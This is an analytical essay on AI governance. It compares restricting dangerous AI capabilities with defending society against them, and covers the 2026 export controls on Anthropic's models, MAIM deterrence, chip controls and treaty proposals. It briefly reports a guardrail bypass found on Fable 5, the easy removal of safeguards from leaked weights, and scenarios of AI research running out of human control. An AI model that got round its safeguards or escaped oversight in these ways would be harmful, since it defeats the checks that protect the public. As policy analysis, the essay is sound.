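# Restrict or defend: how judgements about whether AI can be governed shape strategy

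## What it means to judge AI governable, and the two families of response

AI governance is the work that governments, companies and international bodies do to limit the harm from artificial intelligence while keeping its benefits. Much of it concerns advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems that approach or exceed human ability, including in dangerous fields such as hacking or the design of pathogens. People in the field disagree about where the effort should go. Some want to limit which capabilities developers build and who gets to use them. Others expect the capabilities to spread regardless, and would rather put the money into software, hospitals and power grids that can withstand an attack. This choice often depends on an earlier judgement, sometimes unstated, about whether anyone can control the technology.

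### A model that finds software flaws

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its new model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software's developers had not known about them. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but outsiders have had similar results. Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, according to R&D World, in *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*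 (2026).

A model like this is as useful to people attacking software as to people fixing it. Anthropic withheld it from general release and shared it with partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and with over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also warned that people with worse intentions would soon have similar capabilities.

A government in this position can try to limit who gets such models, or it can try to harden the systems that the models could be used to attack. The US government did some of each in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 30 days to step up the protection of federal systems, help places such as rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, and set up a clearinghouse through which companies and officials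 find, check and patch software flaws. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Trump specified in the order that this section must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

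Ten days later the government went beyond voluntary measures and imposed an export control that barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Amazon had found what officials believed was a way around the guardrails on Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic offered to the public. Anthropic responded to the export control by switching both models off for its customers, as Gold (2026) described in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to hold back its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first released it to roughly 20 government-approved customers, according to the Los Angeles Times in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

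The export control and the approved-customer list are restrictions, which limit which AI capabilities developers build or who gets access to them. The patching and the help for rural hospitals are part of a defensive strategy, which covers any measure that reduces the harm from capabilities that exist and have spread.

### Training, compute and weights

Arguments about control rely on a few technical terms. Developers train a model by running a very large calculation over text, code and other data until the model's internal numbers, called weights, produce good answers. Using the finished model to answer one question takes only a tiny fraction of that work. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. People usually measure a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. They write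 the totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

A trained model's weights are a file. A company that keeps the file on its own servers can watch what customers do, block some requests and cut people off, which made it possible for Anthropic to comply with an export control. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer cannot shut it off.

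### Controlled by whom, over what, for how long

A governability verdict is a judgement about whether a specified authority can control a specified aspect of AI for a specified period. The claim "AI is ungovernable" specifies none of these, so it is hard to say what would count for or against it.

Whether AI seems governable depends first on which authority would govern it. The US government could reach Anthropic within days, but it had no such hold on Alibaba, the Chinese company whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world. In November 2026 two senior Republicans in Congress published an investigation into American companies that run Chinese models. *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, published by Yeni Şafak, reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash has authorised several Chinese model families.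 The investigators found the full extent of such use difficult to track. American export controls on American models don't affect it. The Chinese government does have a hold on Alibaba. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and Alibaba then released its newest Qwen model without the weights, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. So a person could reasonably think that Washington alone cannot keep attack-capable models off the open internet, but that Washington and Beijing acting in parallel might.

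What the authority is supposed to control matters just as much. The June export control covered two named models. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's findings about Fable and told reporters that he saw no risks in Fable that other public models lacked, the Los Angeles Times reported. If he is right, the government restricted a product while the same capability remained available in other models. The June executive order targets capability instead. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (a frontier model is one of the most advanced of its day). Even so, the coverage stayed uncertain for months. The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026,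 *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration had still not published the framework and that nobody outside could be sure which models it covered. One could also ask whether an authority can control chips, large training runs, the release of weights or a particular use, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for each.

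A restriction may also be short-lived. Anthropic disabled its two models on 12 June and the Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The government chose to end that restriction, but a restriction can also lapse because other developers catch up. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. Over a longer period, training also gets cheaper. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the example of GPT-3, a language model that cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance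 for a tenth of that. By 2024, on one estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A regulator supervising everyone able to train such a model would have had few companies to supervise in 2020 and many more by 2024. Supervising only the leading developers at any given time might have kept the number small.

Once the blanks are filled in, people who seem to disagree can turn out to agree. Judging by what happened in June, it is true that "the US government can decide this month who uses Anthropic's best model". It may well also be true that "no government can keep this kind of flaw-finding from criminals for good". Three US cybersecurity bodies seem to think so. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that, in a joint statement of 2 December 2026, they said they expected the capabilities of frontier models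 to come into widespread use, including by cybercriminals and the country's adversaries. Someone thinking of the June episode will call AI governable and someone thinking of the criminals will call it ungovernable, even if they agree on all the facts.

### Five steps from a capability to its harm

A more exact form of the division between restriction and defence comes from Bernardi and colleagues, who break the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps. In *development*, someone creates a capability. In *diffusion*, it becomes available to various users. In *use*, someone applies it in a way that could cause harm, whether on purpose or by accident. *Initial harm* is the first bad event, and *impact* is that event's consequences for lives, money or national security. Their running example is a criminal who has a language model write deceptive emails to a company's staff.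 The initial harm occurs if the emails work and he gets into the company's files. The impact might be that he sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state.

A government or a company can step in before any of the five. Applied to the software flaws, the chain looks like this:

| Step | What happens | A measure that acts here | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find and exploit flaws | The company refrains, or trains the model to refuse harmful requests | Restriction |
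| Diffusion | The model, or one like it, reaches more people | Access for approved partners only | Restriction |
| Use | Someone turns the model on a hospital's network | Credible threat of prosecution | Defence |
| Initial harm | The intruder gets in | Patches for the flaw before he tries | Defence |
| Impact | The hospital loses its systems and patients suffer | Backup power, rehearsed plans for recovery | Defence |

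Bernardi and colleagues place prosecution early in the chain, even though it comes after the crime, because it works mainly by deterring people. They call everything at the last three steps adaptation and divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy, so "defence" in their paper is narrower than "defensive strategy" needs to be in most of the wider debate.

They define adaptation as reducing expected harm while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". This gives a test for sorting measures. If a model's capabilities and the set of people who have it stay the same, a patch for OpenBSD still helps, but an export control does not. Some measures involve both restriction and adaptation. Project Glasswing, for example, limits who has the model so that defenders can patch first.

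Bernardi and colleagues wrote the paper because they thought work on advanced AI had focused too much on the first two steps. Restriction gets harder as more people can afford to train a capable model. Restrictions can also be bypassed. Small teams with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, and Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Restriction also blocks good uses along with bad ones. A filter that keeps a model from discussing virology hinders both terrorists and people trying to cure diseases. Bernardi and colleagues still see a role for restriction and describe adaptation as its complement throughout.

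They compare the two families of response with the two halves of climate policy. Climate mitigation cuts net emissions of carbon dioxide, the source of the problem. Climate adaptation adjusts society to the warming that happens anyway, and it receives about 27% of climate finance, according to an OECD estimate they quote. The comparison shows why one would want both, since few people think sea walls make it unnecessary to cut emissions. It fits less well in another respect, because carbon dioxide doesn't help society adapt to warming, while the AI model an intruder wants is also the best tool for finding the flaws he would exploit. Restricting the model's spread can therefore hinder defenders too.

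### Uranium and encryption

Much of the intuition about whether AI is controllable comes from two older technologies.

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of control that has, to a degree, worked. They depend on enriched uranium, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe as a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. Nuclear technology also has facilities that outsiders can observe, and it occupies a narrow corner of the economy. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, contrasts it with AI on these two points, drawing on a chapter by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about the prospects for arms control. Governments controlled the uranium bottleneck through a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and, at times, military confrontation. People who favour restriction conclude that states can keep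 a dangerous technology in few hands for a long time if it depends on something scarce and visible and if they will accept the effort and risk. For AI, they usually point to compute, because training the most advanced models takes great numbers of specialised chips. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that AI has any equivalent of uranium. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that inspection would work, because civilian and military AI are so alike that an inspector could verify a limit only by looking at algorithms and data that a state has good reason to hide.

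Encryption software is the standard example of a technology that governments stopped trying to control. In the 1990s the US government restricted its export, arguing that criminals would use it to hide their communications from the police. It also proposed that encryption products contain a back door for officials, and it criminally investigated a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act for releasing encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm. The courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The usual conclusion is that software is information, that people will copy it whatever the law says, and that controls mostly burden honest users.

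Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of encryption controls as part of a case against restriction, but the facts they give support a slightly narrower conclusion than the one usually drawn. Judges and officials ended the controls, so the government lost or gave up its authority to restrict encryption, which is different from keeping that authority and finding it useless. The history can be used to argue that controlling AI is unwise, but an argument that control is impossible would also need evidence of how far encryption had spread while the controls were still in force.

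The two precedents also concern different things. Enrichment is a process that needs a plant, which makes it comparable to a large training run. The code on the T-shirt was a finished product that anyone could copy, more like the weights of an open model. A person could consistently apply the nuclear lesson to training and the encryption lesson to released weights.

### The usual pairing

People commonly match their strategy to their judgement of whether AI can be governed. If some authority can control the spread of advanced AI, they reason, it should do so through nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from more actors, as with nuclear weapons, or through verified treaties and international agencies. If no authority can, they conclude that society should build its defences, and perhaps let the technology spread so that defenders have it too. Kapoor and Narayanan, for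 example, write that if nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, the urgent priority is resilience, by which they mean the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm.

This claim is partly about what people believe and partly about what follows from those beliefs, and either part could be wrong. Anthropic doesn't fit it well. The company said in April that Mythos-like capabilities would soon proliferate, but it restricted the model anyway because it thought defenders could do a great deal of patching with a short lead. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that government testing before release, if done well, could give defenders useful time. Someone could also think strict control is possible and still reject it, because of the medical research it would delay or the powers it would give a government that had to license every model and perhaps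 restrict the movement of researchers. Whether a few months of control are worth having depends on what defenders can do in that time and what harm the control does, and even a fully specified judgement about whether AI can be governed doesn't establish either.

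## The case for keeping dangerous AI from hostile actors

A few months' head start helps defenders who can patch their software in that time, but it helps much less against an engineered virus or an attack on a water plant whose software nobody has updated in decades. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known case for nonproliferation in AI, based on threats of this kind. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but much of their argument concerns far less capable systems.

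### Why one success is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, as an example of what amateurs can do. The cult had limited expertise, yet it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They expect that AI could guide a similar group through designing a lethal pathogen, obtaining the materials to make it and dispersing it. Unlike sarin, a pathogen can replicate, so a small release could start a pandemic.

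They make a similar argument about infrastructure. Someone who hijacked enough digital thermostats could switch them on and off every few minutes, and the resulting power surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace. When they wrote, only states and very skilled operators could mount attacks this sophisticated, but capable AI hackers would let novices do so too. AI-assisted attacks might also be harder to trace, so fear of punishment would deter fewer people.

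People who favour wide access to AI answer that defenders would have it too. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this argument for some technologies, which they think should spread freely, but reject it for pathogens and critical infrastructure. Developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a virus, and many viruses still have no cure. Operators of infrastructure often can't install a patch because the system has to run without interruption, or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. They have to close every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues exempt software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, so Mozilla's fixes to Firefox are not evidence against them. Their case for denying access covers the capabilities in which attackers have a lasting and catastrophic advantage, so it depends on whether attackers do have that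 advantage.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

Governments keep nuclear weapons from terrorists mainly by keeping enriched uranium from them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips the same way, a policy they call *compute security*. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, would do most of the work. A company selling high-end chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres and check the number of chips against the declared inventory. Tamper-evident cameras like those used in nuclear verification would monitor the sites between visits, and officials would confirm that chips declared obsolete had been scrapped. The precedents are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which states coordinate exports of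 fissile material, and the Australia Group, which does similar work for chemical and biological weapons.

Chip makers could build some of the enforcement into the chips themselves. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from several known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most about 150 kilometres away. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this method is accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in. Makers could also design chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a new cryptographic signature, much as Apple can disable a stolen iPhone. Another option is to make chips that connect only to chips on an approved list.

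Restricting chips can keep a dangerous model from a terrorist group only if the model requires a lot of them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests, and say the relationship has held across fifteen orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that a group short of chips will trail the leaders, but it doesn't establish how many chips a group needs for a particular harmful task. The policy researcher Helen Toner also objects that any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap to reach.

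A group that steals a trained model doesn't have to train its own. *Information security* therefore means guarding the weights. AI developers are responsible for this, and governments press them to prioritise it. The precedent is the secrecy around weapons research. Hendrycks and colleagues regard some of the work as routine, such as fixing known vulnerabilities in a developer's computers. They think it is much harder to deal with insiders, including employees who leak weights out of ideological conviction, without slowing everyone else down. Guarding weights works only if every developer of a sufficiently dangerous model does it, because a single open release in any country gives the capability to everyone. American companies therefore depend on restraint by Chinese companies such as Alibaba.

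*AI security* covers safeguards in the model and around it. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and they watch for misuse and check who their customers are, much as firms that make DNA to order screen the orders for known pathogens. This works only if the safeguards withstand determined attempts to get past them. Amazon apparently found a way around the guardrails on Fable 5 in June, which suggests that they don't always. The weights also have to stay with the company, because safeguards are easy to remove from a copy. Hendrycks and colleagues propose all three measures together because they expect each to fail sometimes.

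### Sabotage in place of a treaty

They don't think any of this would stop a great power, which has its own engineers and spies and can get chips. They don't expect a treaty to stop one either. Under the moratorium proposals they discuss, the major powers would halt development once tests found hazardous abilities such as hacking or autonomous operation. But armed forces want those abilities, and without a way to verify the halt, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue itself. They are also sceptical of an American "Manhattan Project" to reach superintelligence first, because satellites would detect the facility and China would be unlikely to wait for it to succeed.

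They expect rivals to sabotage such a project, and argue that this prospect already restrains the great powers. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that races towards superintelligence could dominate its rivals militarily if it succeeds, and puts everyone in danger if it loses control of the system. A rival has reason to stop the project in both cases, and many ways to do so. It can start with espionage, move on to secretly corrupting a training run, then openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building it normally and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still get at it during construction.

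The main target of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no humans involved. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of a model working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper argues that developers who started a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards would probably lose control of it.

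To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, and to build data centres far from cities. They want the data centres left unfortified, following the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences that might have tempted one side to strike first. Rivals could demand inspections in return for leaving a project alone. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections, reporting only whether a site complied so that its secrets are not revealed. Their strategy therefore includes verified agreements, but they think states will accept them only once the threat of sabotage exists.

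This position combines two judgements about how far AI can be governed. The first is that great powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and can do so as long as the necessary chips are scarce. The second is that no authority can forbid a great power from building superintelligence, but its rivals can make the attempt very risky. The second judgement depends on the first, because an extremist group with a large stock of chips might not respond to threats at all.

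### Would the threat deter anyone?

A threat deters a state only if ignoring it would leave the state worse off than giving in. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues doubt that threatening to attack a superintelligence project meets this condition. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers an attack, so it might as well press on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote this argument and reply that pressing on has other drawbacks. The state would have to spend research money on protecting its data centres. By refusing to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions and give its rivals grounds for harsher measures. This reply is strongest if those measures include missiles or threats to other assets, which would bring the deterrent closer to a threat of war.

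Rehman and his colleagues also worry that a state might attack too early because its spies had misjudged a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whatever anyone thinks of MAIM. That seems only partly right, because *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects, and a government with such weapons ready could more easily launch them by mistake.

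Other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because retaliation would be less reliable and a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't involve retaliation, because a state acts before its rival's project succeeds. They compare this with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison makes their position clearer but less reassuring, since preventive attacks on a great power are considerably riskier than preventive attacks on Iran.

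The red line also raises problems. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier limits. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that a state could expand its computing and automate its research so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. He also gives the reply that vague limits can still deter. No NATO country has announced exactly what a Russian jet would have to do to be shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would ever shoot.

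Delaney breaks MAIM into three claims and estimates a probability for each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happened too, he gives a 60% chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, and he notes that they affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the US to hit back. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default, which suggests a probability well above 25%. Delaney treats whether states *should* aim for MAIM as a separate question, which depends partly on how bad a nuclear war would be and how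 much the extra time would help in making AI safe.

The two halves of the strategy also conflict over security. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the lax security at most AI companies as a reason sabotage would work. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on. Security around the weights would then have to keep out terrorist groups but let in foreign intelligence services. That is possible as long as states are much better hackers than terrorists, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves argue that AI will give small groups abilities that only states used to have.

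### What American chip controls are now for

The American export controls on chips are the closest existing measure to compute security, but their main target has always been China. BIS introduced them in October 2022 and, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), described them as restricting exports that would help China modernise its armed forces and extend its surveillance. The rules came closest to the Hendrycks strategy in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework set up worldwide licensing for chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, described its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors. In May 2025, the Trump administration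 announced that it would not enforce the framework.

The policy has since both tightened and loosened. In January 2026 BIS began case-by-case reviews of applications to export Nvidia's H200, a powerful data-centre chip, to China. It had previously refused them by default. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires sellers to certify that American customers will face no delays and caps shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. Buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users. BIS said it made the change to maintain American technological superiority.

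Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting time on them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries (The National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). A US rule in force since 19 November restricts this practice. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop anyone from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It is uncertain whether existing law authorises the rule. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and the law firm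 WilmerHale notes that the bureau had asked Congress for a new law to cover it (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

These controls are poor tools against terrorists. A small group could rent far fewer than 750 chips, and could do so through a company registered in a country the rule doesn't cover. The same rule removed the 2025 control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although the June order against Anthropic shows that Washington can still restrict a named model at short notice. The controls can plausibly limit how much computing power Chinese companies have, which Morrison Foerster describes as their purpose since 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues blur the distinction between stopping terrorists and limiting China. They present chip tracking as a way to stop terrorists, but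 their example of smuggling is a firm in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. They also need China's help to keep weights out of terrorists' hands.

The tracking they proposed may soon become law. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea potentially infeasible in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia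 has since said it will require some overseas data centres to use a tool that verifies their chips' location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

The Chip Security Act may prove weaker than the nuclear model behind it. The version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move smuggled chips before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors give little or no warning.

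## The case for halting or slowing frontier AI by verified agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a moratorium to fail because no great power could check that its rivals had stopped. Some people who fear superintelligence at least as much as they do have tried to design ways to verify compliance, including David Abecassis, the critic who thinks an intelligence recursion could be over before rivals had time to sabotage it.

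Proposals for an international AI agency became prominent in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. A month later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he would favour an AI agency on that model. Such an agency could inspect large data centres and write safety standards for developers everywhere. In the strongest versions, it would also license large training runs. The early proposals gave little detail on what the agency would forbid or how it would detect cheating, but two later plans cover both at length.

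### A ceiling on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In November 2025, members of its governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until there is a known way to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

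Advocates of halting or slowing frontier AI want researchers to solve *alignment* first, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend. A model's goals emerge from training instead of being written by developers, and nobody can read them off the weights or correct them by hand. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Governments strictly regulate nuclear plants over risks hundreds of times less likely.

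A halt in one country wouldn't last. By the proposal's estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under the proposal, the two countries would therefore run the agreement together and press everyone else to join. They would form an executive council, which could later admit other powers. A technical body under the council would track chips, oversee training and propose changes to the rules. New council decisions would need both governments' consent, and either government could veto the technical body's decisions.

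The central rule would prohibit anyone from using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show officials its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

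Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit training compute instead because inspectors can measure it. They set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and to leave a margin in case algorithms improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and 50 to 100 models had already passed the ceiling. Treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the US and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But nobody can scrap open-weight models that thousands of people have downloaded, so the draft restricts only their further training.

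The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is roughly what sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in a week, and a hobbyist is unlikely to reach it by accident. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, are also the most computing power anyone could keep in one place without monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and move it to a declared site. The chip limit helps enforce the training limit, because sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

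A cap on compute would weaken as algorithms improved. The proposal cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^24 now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold. The draft therefore bans research that would lead to more capable general AI or make cheating harder to detect, but allows narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Governments would monitor compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

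If a state outside the agreement continued developing frontier AI, members would first impose export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions. As a last resort, they could disrupt the project by other means. Such disruption would resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that the two leading powers would be on the same side.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also regard bans on research as a bad idea in most fields. But they think racing towards superintelligence is riskier still, mainly because people could lose control of it. They don't think better defences would be enough, because they believe superintelligence would very probably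 lead to at least one catastrophic technology that nobody could defend against.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants AI development to continue at a slower pace. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict that it will happen.

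Kokotajlo explained its four principles in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The most important is to *buy time* by forbidding an intelligence explosion, which is similar to the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter.

The next element is *open research*, under which companies would publish how they train their models and what is running in their research data centres, so that outside scientists and rival governments could spot dangerous work. Customers' conversations would stay private, as would the model weights, so that the safeguards stay in place. Kokotajlo relies mainly on hardening society to protect against terrorists who misuse AI anyway, so it is possible to support both a strict treaty and a defensive strategy.

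The third principle is to *spread AI widely*, so that several companies in several countries reach a similar level and no one company or president has an overwhelming lead. Kokotajlo expects this to follow largely from the first two.

The last is to *keep progress reversible*. The world would go on building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would start with far more computing power than before. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. He wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres without killing anyone, an arrangement the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Chips could be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival government. The US could also build its new data centres in a country like Mongolia, and China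 in one like Canada, where the rival could seize them. Staff would probably wreck the chips before handing them over.

Each country would regulate its own companies and verify what the others were doing, without a world regulator. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes how the pace would change. In the early 2030s the two governments advance capabilities under a shared ceiling that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI roughly as able as the best human experts. They keep these systems in sealed, closely watched data centres and use them to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040, or later if alignment takes longer.

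Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the interview, report that the scenario's writers put the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens, but he still thinks every alternative is worse.

### Where the two plans differ

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with few exceptions | Frontier training continues under a ceiling that rises |
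| Research | Banned if it advances general AI | Allowed, and public |
| Duration | Until superintelligence can be made safe, perhaps decades | About a decade, longer if alignment remains unsolved |
| Who decides | The US and China, each with a veto | National regulators, within limits that governments agree |

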